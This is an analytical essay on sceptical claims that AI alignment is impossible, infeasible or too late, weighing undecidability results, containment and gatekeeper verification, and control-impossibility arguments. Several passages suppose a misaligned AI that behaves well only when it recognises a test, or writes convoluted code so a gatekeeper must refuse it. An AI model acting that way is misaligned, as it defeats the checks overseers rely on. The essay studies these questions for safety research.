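# Is AI alignment impossible, infeasible, or only too late? Three sceptical claims and what each implies for the value of research

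## What are the three claims, and how do they differ?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. The problem arises because developers train a large network on text, examples and rewards and then test what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, people could lose their lives or control of their future. Parts of the work have gone better than researchers feared, but Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, alignment researchers quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, both regard the oversight of systems smarter than humans as a test that still lies ahead.

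Sceptics doubt that the work will succeed, and they mean different things by it.

The *impossibility claim* is that no method could align the systems in question, even with unlimited time, computation and talent. A perpetual motion machine is impossible in this sense, because an inventor with unlimited money and a thousand years would still fail to build one. Yudkowsky (2008), one of the founders of alignment research, uses this example in *On Doing the Impossible*. He writes that because we understand gears, we can prove that no collection of them obeying known physics will run for ever.

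The *infeasibility claim* is that a method exists but needs more computation or ability than humanity could ever apply. For example, trying every key is a sound method for reading a message encrypted with a 256-bit key, but there are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

The *deadline claim* is that alignment could be solved given enough time, but won't be solved before dangerous systems exist. Similarly, a laboratory might have the right method and enough money to develop a vaccine, but finish it only after the epidemic has killed the people it was meant for.

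*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes an old passage in which Yudkowsky compares all three claims. Yudkowsky writes that calling the task theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He says there are "any number of vaguely plausible reasons" why the task might be humanly impossible. At the time, he considered a third outcome likelier still: people could solve the problem, but will not do the work soon enough.

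### One scale for all three

A single quantity separates the claims. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a research problem as having a threshold, D: people solve the problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before that. D is the problem's difficulty. Now let T be the date on which someone builds the first dangerous system, R(T) the resources that people will have spent on alignment by then, and R_max the most that humanity could ever spend. The claims become:

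- impossibility: D is infinite;
- infeasibility: D is finite, but larger than R_max;
- deadline: D is no larger than R_max, but larger than R(T).

Whoever thinks that D is no larger than R(T) expects success.

In all three cases D exceeds R(T), so all three claims imply that alignment will not be solved by T, which is why people confuse them so easily. They differ only in what they imply would happen if T came later or the budget grew. This difference is close to what writers on priorities call tractability, the share of a problem that they expect a given percentage increase in resources to solve.

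Chris Olah of Anthropic drew such a scale for alignment, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP (the open question whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) and impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) attaches person-years to the marks. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment has so far taken an estimated 3,600 to 27,000, and the essay's guess is that the job is 10 to 20 per cent done. If each remaining per cent takes as much effort as each per cent so far, D lies between 18,000 person-years (3,600 divided by 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 0.1). The United States funded Apollo, so humanity could fund this. But the essay also makes a deadline claim: it assumes that perhaps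 5 to 20 years remain, and concludes that at the present rate the work will very likely not be finished by then. Its numbers come from rough estimates that the essayist asked Claude and ChatGPT to make, and the two chatbots differed by a factor of about two on the effort so far.

Hubinger rates the difficulty a little higher. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that nobody has yet ruled out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. He is "somewhat skeptical" that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

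The position of P versus NP on Olah's line also shows a problem with treating D as one number. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, based on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how far mathematicians have got. That is roughly the effort that went into steam-engine safety and a small fraction of what went into Apollo, yet Olah's line places P versus NP beyond Apollo. The essay explains that very few people are able to do the work, so a government cannot speed it up by hiring. The Global Priorities Project grants the general point that resources are not all alike. This point matters most for the infeasibility claim, which has one version about computation and another about ability. If a problem needs a kind of thinking that no human can do, another hundred thousand human researchers would not bring the solution any nearer,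 so person-years are the wrong unit for D.

A low D does not refute the deadline claim, because R(T) may be lower still. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a case where D is small and within a company's reach. The company knows how to align a superintelligence and knows that doing so takes time, but it skips the work for fear that a competitor will build one first.

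### Four things to fix first

"Alignment is impossible" and "alignment is possible" become true or false only once the speaker specifies the standard of success, the class of systems, the methods allowed and how long alignment must last. Remmelt (2025), in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, complained that researchers tend to assert solvability in one confident sentence, supported at best by a loose analogy, and asked them to explain each term.

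The three claims differ most in their standard of success. Yampolskiy sets the strictest, certainty, and concludes that the best we can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100 per cent safe. Remmelt allows a small failure rate, but the controllers must be able to guarantee a high minimum probability of keeping the system from causing human extinction. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets the most lenient standard, bare survival: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

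Standards for alignment also differ in kind. Yampolskiy collects several dozen definitions of the problem, including building AIs that "will not do nasty things", and combines them into one question: how can humanity remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence? A benevolent superintelligence that ran the world on people's behalf would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Yampolskiy's, because people would not be in control.

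A claim can cover any program, any superintelligence, or only the systems that engineers choose to build. Yampolskiy grants that a static program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, because engineers can check its source code. His paper is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves the easier ones to future work. He reasons, correctly, that a solution to the hardest case would also solve the easier ones, but a proof that nobody can align the hardest case would leave every easier case open. Yampolskiy's answer is that advancing technology will eventually make the hardest case unavoidable, which is a forecast and needs its own defence. Some definitions he quotes are wider still and cover every advanced AI anywhere in the world, so one careless builder would count as failure.

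*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align AI in each. At level 2, training on human feedback is enough. At level 9, nobody can align a system built by deep learning, the present way of making AI, and researchers must find a new paradigm. Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle only at level 10. A sceptic who believes in level 9 can therefore say that alignment is impossible with current methods, but not that it is impossible in principle. The budget R_max also depends on methods, since it is far larger if AI systems may do some of the research.

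Whether alignment is possible can depend entirely on how long the system must stay aligned. If an aligned system has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong in any given year, the probability that it stays aligned for ten years is 0.999^10, or 99 per cent. Over a thousand years the probability is 37 per cent, and over unlimited time it falls to zero. The total risk over unlimited time stays small only if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent.

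The notes *alignment is infinite* argue that the thinking alignment requires has no end as long as development goes on, and that no finite method could do it all in advance. If each year requires a fixed amount of effort, the total over an endless future is infinite, even if every year's share is manageable. The scale records this as D = ∞, as it does for perpetual motion, but the two cases are very different because the inventor of a perpetual motion machine cannot succeed for even the first year. *Ten Levels* makes a related distinction between a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes and one that works on systems just capable enough to lower the overall risk, for instance by doing alignment research themselves.

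One statement of the problem comes close to specifying all four. In another passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky says an impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI cannot rewrite itself while its way of making decisions stays knowably stable, or that nobody can knowably tie those decisions to the consequences its programmers chose. In both cases the standard is a low bound on the total probability of failure, and in the first the bound must hold over many rounds of self-modification. The class is AIs that change themselves, and "cannot" rules out every method.

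A worked example shows how much depends on the standard alone. Suppose a sceptic has fixed everything else: the system is one superintelligence that a company chooses to build, any method is allowed, and alignment must last a century. The sceptic expects the world to spend 100,000 person-years on the problem by T and thinks it could never spend more than 100 million. The sceptic also believes that reducing the chance of failure to f takes 200,000 × (1/f − 1) person-years. The numbers and the formula are invented. The only features of the formula that matter are that the required work grows as f falls and that no finite amount of work achieves perfect safety.

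| Chance of failure allowed (f) | D, in person-years | What the sceptic must then hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 22,000 | solved in time |
| 50 per cent | 200,000 | the deadline claim |
| one in a million | about 200 billion | the infeasibility claim |
| zero | infinite | the impossibility claim |

The sceptic holds the same beliefs about AI in every row. Only the standard changes, and that is enough to move the sceptic from optimism in the top row to each of the three claims in the rows below.

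*AGI Ruin* and Yampolskiy set standards near opposite ends of the first column. *AGI Ruin* asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors" and expects that people will not get even this, but it says that none of its argument is about anything being impossible in principle. Yampolskiy holds to the bottom row, arguing that where the existence of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety." That argument is open to question, because a person can accept that certainty is out of reach and still care a great deal whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 90.

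### Two senses of "impossible"

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the word "impossible". In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky notes that people use it to mean either a mathematical proof of impossibility, conditional on specified axioms, or "I can't see any way to do that." He admits that all his own uses had been of the second type. He had once ignored the problem of Friendly AI, his early name for aligned AI, because it was "obviously impossible", and later took it up as merely extremely difficult.

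In the first sense, "impossible" describes the problem, and D = ∞ as long as the axioms describe the real case. In the second, it describes the speaker's understanding. Someone who sees no way forward has learned that the solution is not obvious, which is consistent with an infinite D but also with a D that a few more years of work would reach. A companion essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, adds gradations between these senses: something can be truly impossible, humanly impossible, or impossible for a particular person. Yudkowsky writes there that Friendly AI is "not truly impossible, I can see that much" and that he does not know how to guess about the rest, though a few lines later he says that building a Friendly AI is impossible.

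Out of context, that last sentence is an impossibility claim, and it has been quoted as one. Yampolskiy's survey of earlier opinion quotes the essay twice. It lists the passage with "not truly impossible" among the views of people who think control is achievable, and a sentence ending "Friendly AI is impossible" among the objections to that view. Yampolskiy knows the distinction, since he quotes Yudkowsky's two senses in his introduction and says that his own paper aims to show impossibility in the first sense, with proofs where he can supply them.

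He also writes that a problem could in principle be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, and that in 2022 nobody knew with any confidence which of these held for the control of AI. He argues in the rest of the paper for "unsolvable", which corresponds to an infinite D. "Partially solvable" fits a problem that people can solve to a lower standard, or for a narrower class of systems. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about all programs undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly in every case, so the term applies primarily to verifying that a given system meets a standard, rather than to building one that does. "Solvable" covers every finite D, whether the solution would need more computation than the world will ever have, arrives ten years too late or is found tomorrow.

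## Do undecidability theorems show that alignment is impossible?

The best-known mathematical argument for the impossibility claim comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Several papers prove that no program could correctly sort all other programs into safe and unsafe ones. These proofs are about verifying systems. The impossibility claim also requires that nobody can build a safe system, which does not follow from the proofs.

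### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to tell, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, while one that keeps adding one to a number never will. Running a program can show that it stops but not that it runs for ever, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

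In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run for ever. Suppose there were such a program, H, that always finished and correctly answered "halts" or "runs for ever". A program is text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself. We could therefore write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H answers "halts", G loops for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, H's answer is about G itself, and G does the opposite. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

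The same trick disposes of a perfect safety checker. Suppose that a company owned a program called Check, which could read any program and correctly answer whether running it would ever harm anyone. Take any program Q and write a new program P with two instructions:

1. Run Q, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Release a toxin.

Q cannot hurt anyone while it is sealed off, so P does harm exactly when it reaches the second instruction, which happens exactly when Q halts. Check would therefore answer "harmful" if Q halts and "harmless" if Q runs for ever. This would solve the halting problem for every Q, so Check cannot exist either.

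*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that needs only a few lines of code. A program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. A perfect checker would therefore settle the conjecture by reading the program.

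In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same holds for harm and for any other property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code or of the way it runs. The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's theorem* gives the example of halting within five steps, which anyone can check by running the program for five steps. It adds that, for properties the theorem does cover, a procedure may still work for a large class of programs, though none works for all.

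### What each paper assumes and concludes

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues brought the argument to wide attention in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They require that no human comes to harm, with no errors allowed. They prove that the "harming problem", deciding whether an arbitrary program will harm humans when run on an arbitrary input, is undecidable. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that it must be able to simulate any program on any input and that its language must include at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

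In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they limit this claim to "total containment" in the abstract and concede in a new passage that, at best, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. Such an error rate is a problem only for someone who demands certainty.

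Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use a different standard. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that looks at an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. The judge must reject at least one output, and for each input it must accept at least one. Under these assumptions, no program can decide for every AI whether it is aligned. They illustrate this with an AI that runs a copy of the supposed checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves if it is "misaligned". Their conclusion is the opposite of the sceptic's. Since nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built, they argue, engineers should build AIs whose alignment is guaranteed from the start. The journal version,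 *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), repeats this conclusion.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is more precise about what the checker cannot do. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper reads their code before letting them run. The programs may perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rules concern only what a program visibly does, and the gatekeeper must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is "never perform the forbidden operation", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation happens, but no rulebook for the gatekeeper, however long, approves all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Two other rules are that the output must not depend on a secret and that the program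 must eventually answer every request. For each of these, no rulebook can correctly list either all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

The paper also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that makes no mistakes cannot issue the certificate, so the search never ends and the program stays safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. Pérez-Acle nevertheless states that the theorems do not show that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

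### Checking every program and building one

All these theorems are about checking every possible program, but someone who wants an aligned AI needs only one aligned program. A program that does nothing is harmless, and this can be proved in one line. Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if some programs are aligned, because it covers only properties that some programs have. If no program were aligned, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would always be right, so alignment would be decidable.

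A program that does nothing is useless. It shows only that some programs can be proved safe despite undecidability, and leaves open how capable such a program could be. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers have proved that a much more useful program, an operating system, was correctly implemented. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

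Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, and their extra assumption is meant to answer it. They reason that if a superintelligence can run any program, predicting its behaviour is as hard as predicting the behaviour of all programs. This would be true of a machine that carried out any program in its input, including harmful instructions. But a machine can simulate a program without acting on it. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through P by hand and reach the instruction "release a toxin" without carrying it out. CSER similarly points out that engineers could in principle design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

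The more recent article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* has the same gap. It uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. A machine that can run any program has some runs that no general method can predict, but whether it enters one depends on its design and on what people ask it to do.

A second weakness is how much these papers require of a checker. In Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, the control program must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker can refuse any program it cannot prove harmless, so that every program it admits is harmless. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever there is a checkable list containing every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, a gatekeeper already in use, protects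 the core of an operating system by admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe programs, a limitation that programmers accept.

Pérez-Acle's experiments bear on how many safe programs a cautious checker would reject. The first ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never gave a wrong verdict determined whether a program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases. The second used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the programs whose true status was known, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

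This is only mildly reassuring. Random programs of 24 instructions have little in common with an AI system, and a misaligned AI that wrote code for a gatekeeper to inspect would be the adversary the theorems describe. A cautious gatekeeper would still never approve an unsafe program, but the AI could make its useful programs so convoluted that the gatekeeper had to refuse them all.

The claim that designers choose which programs to build is also hard to apply to neural networks, because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. Nobody designs the trained network to be easy to check. Undecidability does not rule out a proof that a particular trained network is aligned, but the fact that other programs have easy proofs does not help anyone find that proof.

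### Systems that halt by design

Melo and colleagues respond by proposing that engineers start from a finite set of components they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only by operations they have proved to preserve alignment. Every system built this way would be aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems. The systems must also always halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives.

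An ordinary feed-forward neural network already halts, since it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input is always L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle engineers could try them all. But with 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge while the system operates. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default answer that the judge accepts.

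Agents are harder, because they run a network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The 2025 version also proposes subtracting a growing penalty from the agent's reward, so that the penalty eventually exceeds any reward the agent could get by continuing.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but halting is not enough. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program, Q, for n steps, and misbehaves if Q has stopped by then. Otherwise it gives a harmless answer. This program halts on every input, but it is aligned exactly when Q never halts, so no checker can determine whether every program of this kind is aligned. In the neural network example, the fixed input length matters as much as the halting.

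The filter is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned. Someone would still have to write a program that recognises harmful plans, including those made by a system cleverer than the people who wrote the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues object instead that restricted systems would be too weak. They write that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence, however, would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and they think this is unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

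The objection has little force against the halting requirement. If a machine performs a billion billion steps a second, a counter that stops it after 2^120 steps would let it run for about 40 billion years, so the limit would not make it any less useful. The objection has more force against the other restrictions, because a system made only of components with proofs, or one simple enough to check exhaustively, might well be weak. Neither side has settled this. Alfonseca and colleagues assert, but do not prove, that the restrictions are incompatible with superintelligence. Melo and colleagues' worked example is a function that keeps a classifier's confidence score between 0 and 1, which is far simpler than a capable agent.

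### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, and if it receives no new input, each state determines the next. If it has not stopped after 2^m steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same cycle for ever. A large enough checker can therefore decide whether any such computer halts, or whether it ever performs a forbidden operation.

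If H handles only machines up to a certain size, the contradiction disappears. G has to contain H, so G can be too big for H to handle, and H need not give any answer about it. Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point about another undecidable problem, recognising which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. For any one size, some algorithm gives the right answer, but the algorithm needed becomes more complex without limit as the size grows.

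Strict undecidability no longer makes D, as defined in the first section, infinite. But 2^m is enormous even for a small computer, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, which falls under the infeasibility claim.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out this escape. AGI here means a system that can perform any computation and rewrite itself without limit. The paper's main theorem is that no general procedure can certify the safety of such systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", that is, without mistakes, without missing any safe system, and with a feasible amount of computation. The proof treats two cases.

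- If the range of inputs is infinite, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some safe systems may have no proof of their safety.
- If the range is finite, Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can decide whether any one fixed system is safe. But an AGI that rewrites itself might turn into any finite system, the paper argues, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them. Here it invokes a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

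The second case is a direct reply to Melo and colleagues, but it has the same gap as before. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. People can still prove that a particular statement does, much as programmers prove that a sorting routine works on lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain ways of rewriting, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but a small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a system gives the same number in answer to every input, each rewrite raises that number by one, and the only forbidden answer is 1. A system that starts at 0 breaks the rule at its first rewrite. One that starts at 2 keeps changing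 forever and provably never breaks the rule, because the number only goes up. The example satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, so a system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are in fact unsafe.

### Why certainty is out of reach anyway

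Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey several dozen theorems and conjectures of this kind and sort them into five categories.

| Category | Where the limit comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal system or program can settle every question about programs | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes can produce the same data | An agent's behaviour alone does not reveal its preferences |
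| Induction | Many theories fit any finite experience | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Some sets of goals cannot all be met in full | Arrow's theorem about voting |
| Intractability | A solution needs more time or memory than anyone has | Some functions that a deep network computes efficiently would need a vastly larger shallow one |

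The undecidability theorems belong to the first category, which Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the most damaging for AI safety. They conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". Yampolskiy requires certainty, so this conclusion supports his impossibility claim, but it does not support an impossibility claim based on any lower standard.

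Brcic and Yampolskiy give two reasons for the verdict, and the second is better. The first is the limits of deduction, which prevent a guarantee for every program but not for a well-chosen one. The second is that AI systems exist in a physical world whose basic laws nobody knows for certain. A proof about a program describes an idealised machine, and a real machine may behave differently, for instance when a stray particle flips a bit in its memory. This rules out certainty about any physical AI, but the same is true of bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers make safe enough to use.

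The survey contains no method for obtaining a probabilistic guarantee about a superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy also leave open how high the probability would have to be, a question they compare to Pascal's wager.

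## Who argues that no method could ever work, and do the arguments succeed?

The undecidability theorems do not prove the impossibility claim, but its defenders have other arguments. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully control a superintelligence. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who publishes as Remmelt, argue that self-sustaining machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals they started with. A third argument is that human wishes conflict, so no AI could satisfy them all.

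### Is anything short of certainty enough?

Yampolskiy's main argument has three premises:

1. To stay safely in control of a superintelligence, people would have to be able to explain, predict, verify and control what it does.
2. They can do none of this with complete certainty.
3. When human extinction is at stake, anything short of complete certainty is not enough.

He concludes that the control problem has no solution.

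He collects limits from many fields to show that certainty is out of reach. One comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because perfect regulation would leave it no error to respond to. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the temperature has dropped, so it can't hold the temperature exactly constant. The argument is sound, but an ordinary thermostat still keeps a room within a degree or so of its setting, which is accurate enough for the people who use it.

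Another argument, from Yampolskiy, is that no human could fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate thought for each of its states. A calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers accepts about 10^20 different pairs, and anyone who understands addition knows what it should display for each.

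*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* makes the related argument that alignment requires predicting what an AI will do. If an AI's values are its tendencies to act, then knowing its values means predicting its actions. If they are instead something it acquired in training, engineers must either run it to find out what it acquired, which may be dangerous, or predict its behaviour in some other way. Engineers cannot avoid this problem by wiring values in directly, because present systems do not work that way. The essay uses the halting problem to suggest that such prediction may be impossible for a sufficiently general system, though it grants that people can still build particular machines that behave predictably, such as calculators.

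A commenter on the essay replied that most alignment researchers gave up on guarantees long ago. Engineers can still gather evidence without one. For example, if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand cases of the same kind. But a real opportunity to seize power may not be of that kind, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. These are serious problems for testing, but they do not prove that better evidence is unobtainable.

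Yampolskiy also offers his own proof. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!", and distinguishes four types of control by how the car responds.

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
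| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger would benefit from a workout |

His counterexample to explicit control is the order "Disobey!". If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told. He objects to delegated control because it puts the AI in charge instead of people. Even if the AI acts on the wishes that people would have if they were wiser, those wiser people would not be us. The two types of control in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

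The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but not that the machine is dangerous. A car that reports that "Disobey!" makes no sense, and then drives on, has harmed nobody and will still stop when the passenger asks. The objection to delegated control is stronger, since people who hand over every decision have given up control. But Yampolskiy grants that there is a balance between the extremes, where people give up some capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk."

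The argument therefore depends on the premise that a limited risk is unacceptable. Suppose someone will build a superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and safety research can cut the chance of extinction from 50 per cent to 5. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths falls from 4 billion to 400 million. If partial safety had no value, these two outcomes would be equally bad. Yampolskiy himself does not treat them as equally bad, since he ends by saying that we can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts" and calls for more funding for safety research.

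The premise is more plausible when people can still choose not to build the system. A 5 per cent chance of extinction may be far too high to accept for the system's benefits, and Yampolskiy wants governments to consider moratoriums and partial bans. This is a good argument, but it does not require certainty. An asteroid or a pandemic could destroy humanity even if nobody built a superintelligence, so no choice is 100 per cent safe, and people have to compare the risks of building with the risks of not building.

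Yampolskiy could reply that even a small yearly risk adds up. He predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail, and notes that people would have to keep control of a system that never stops learning. But he does not rule out the yearly risk falling fast enough to keep the total small, and a mechanism that is imperfect today may not fail within any period people care about.

Once people accept some small failure rate, nothing in this argument says how large D is.

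### Can only a greater intelligence control a superintelligence?

Yampolskiy has another argument that does not depend on certainty. He claims that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would need something to control the controller, and so on without end.

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, turns this idea into a proof that humans succeed in no possible world. In simplified form it runs:

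1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. To solve the control problem, humans would have to limit what a superintelligence can do.
3. Only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence can limit what it does.
4. So if humans solved the control problem, at least one human would be as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

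The conclusion follows from the premises, but the claim that only an equal can limit a superintelligence is not true by definition. Rudnick defends it by comparison with chess. No human can win a fair game against the chess program AlphaZero, and Rudnick thinks controlling a superintelligence would be like playing such a game with the whole world as the board. But the people who build an AI also choose the starting position. A competent amateur with a king and a queen would beat AlphaZero if it had only a king. Whether the builders of a superintelligence would have so large an advantage is an important empirical question.

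Rudnick considers a counterexample from nature. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high above the ground, where the fungus can grow out of the ant's body and infect other ants. The fungus controls the ant despite being less intelligent. Rudnick answers that the premise covers only superintelligences, and suggests that above some threshold only intelligence can impose limits, but admits that nobody knows why there should be such a threshold. The premise is therefore a conjecture, which cannot support a proof about every possible world.

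Rudnick also takes up the objection that people could give an AI a goal while it is still no more intelligent than they are, and that it might keep the goal as it improved itself. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, illustrate this with Gandhi, who did not want to kill anyone and so would not have wanted to become someone who did. A superintelligence might also simply consent to the limits that people ask for. Rudnick replies by counting only "significant" control, which people must bring about and which must last as long as the AI does. A goal or a promise lasts only until the AI changes its mind, which might happen by accident if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in its memory.

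This shows that nobody can be sure the goal will last. But Rudnick claims that humans fail in every possible world, so one possible world in which the goal lasts would refute the claim. A world in which no cosmic ray ever hits the wrong bit is clearly possible. Rudnick could insist that control must be guaranteed, but then the AI's greater intelligence becomes irrelevant, because a cosmic ray could just as easily corrupt an AI whose controller was its equal. The proof would then depend on the same demand for certainty as Yampolskiy's. His endless series of controllers has a similar weakness, since it ends as soon as one system keeps the goals that its less intelligent builders gave it.

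### Would machines evolve to destroy life?

Landry and Ellen's argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, applies even to an AI that starts with good goals. A system's substrate is the physical material it is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, applies it to AI systems extensive enough to form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. According to the theory, nobody can build such a system to be compatible with biological life, even in principle. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for lay readers, makes the broader claim that any attempt to implement or use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no side, though its author reports becoming less sceptical of the argument while studying it.

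The argument combines four premises:

- **Evolution.** Machines that make their own parts and learn their own code will vary. Variants whose effects help them to persist and multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
- **Population.** There will be so many machine components, over so long a time, that some will eventually spread at the expense of living things.
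- **Physical needs.** Machines need conditions that kill people. For example, manufacturers melt silicon at about 1,400 °C to make chips, while human bodies need something close to room temperature.
- **Control.** A system can detect and correct only a small part of its own effects on the world, but selection acts on all of them.

Landry and Ellen expect machines to drift towards destroying the biosphere without any machine planning it, just as the small dinosaurs from which birds descend did not grow feathers in order to fly.

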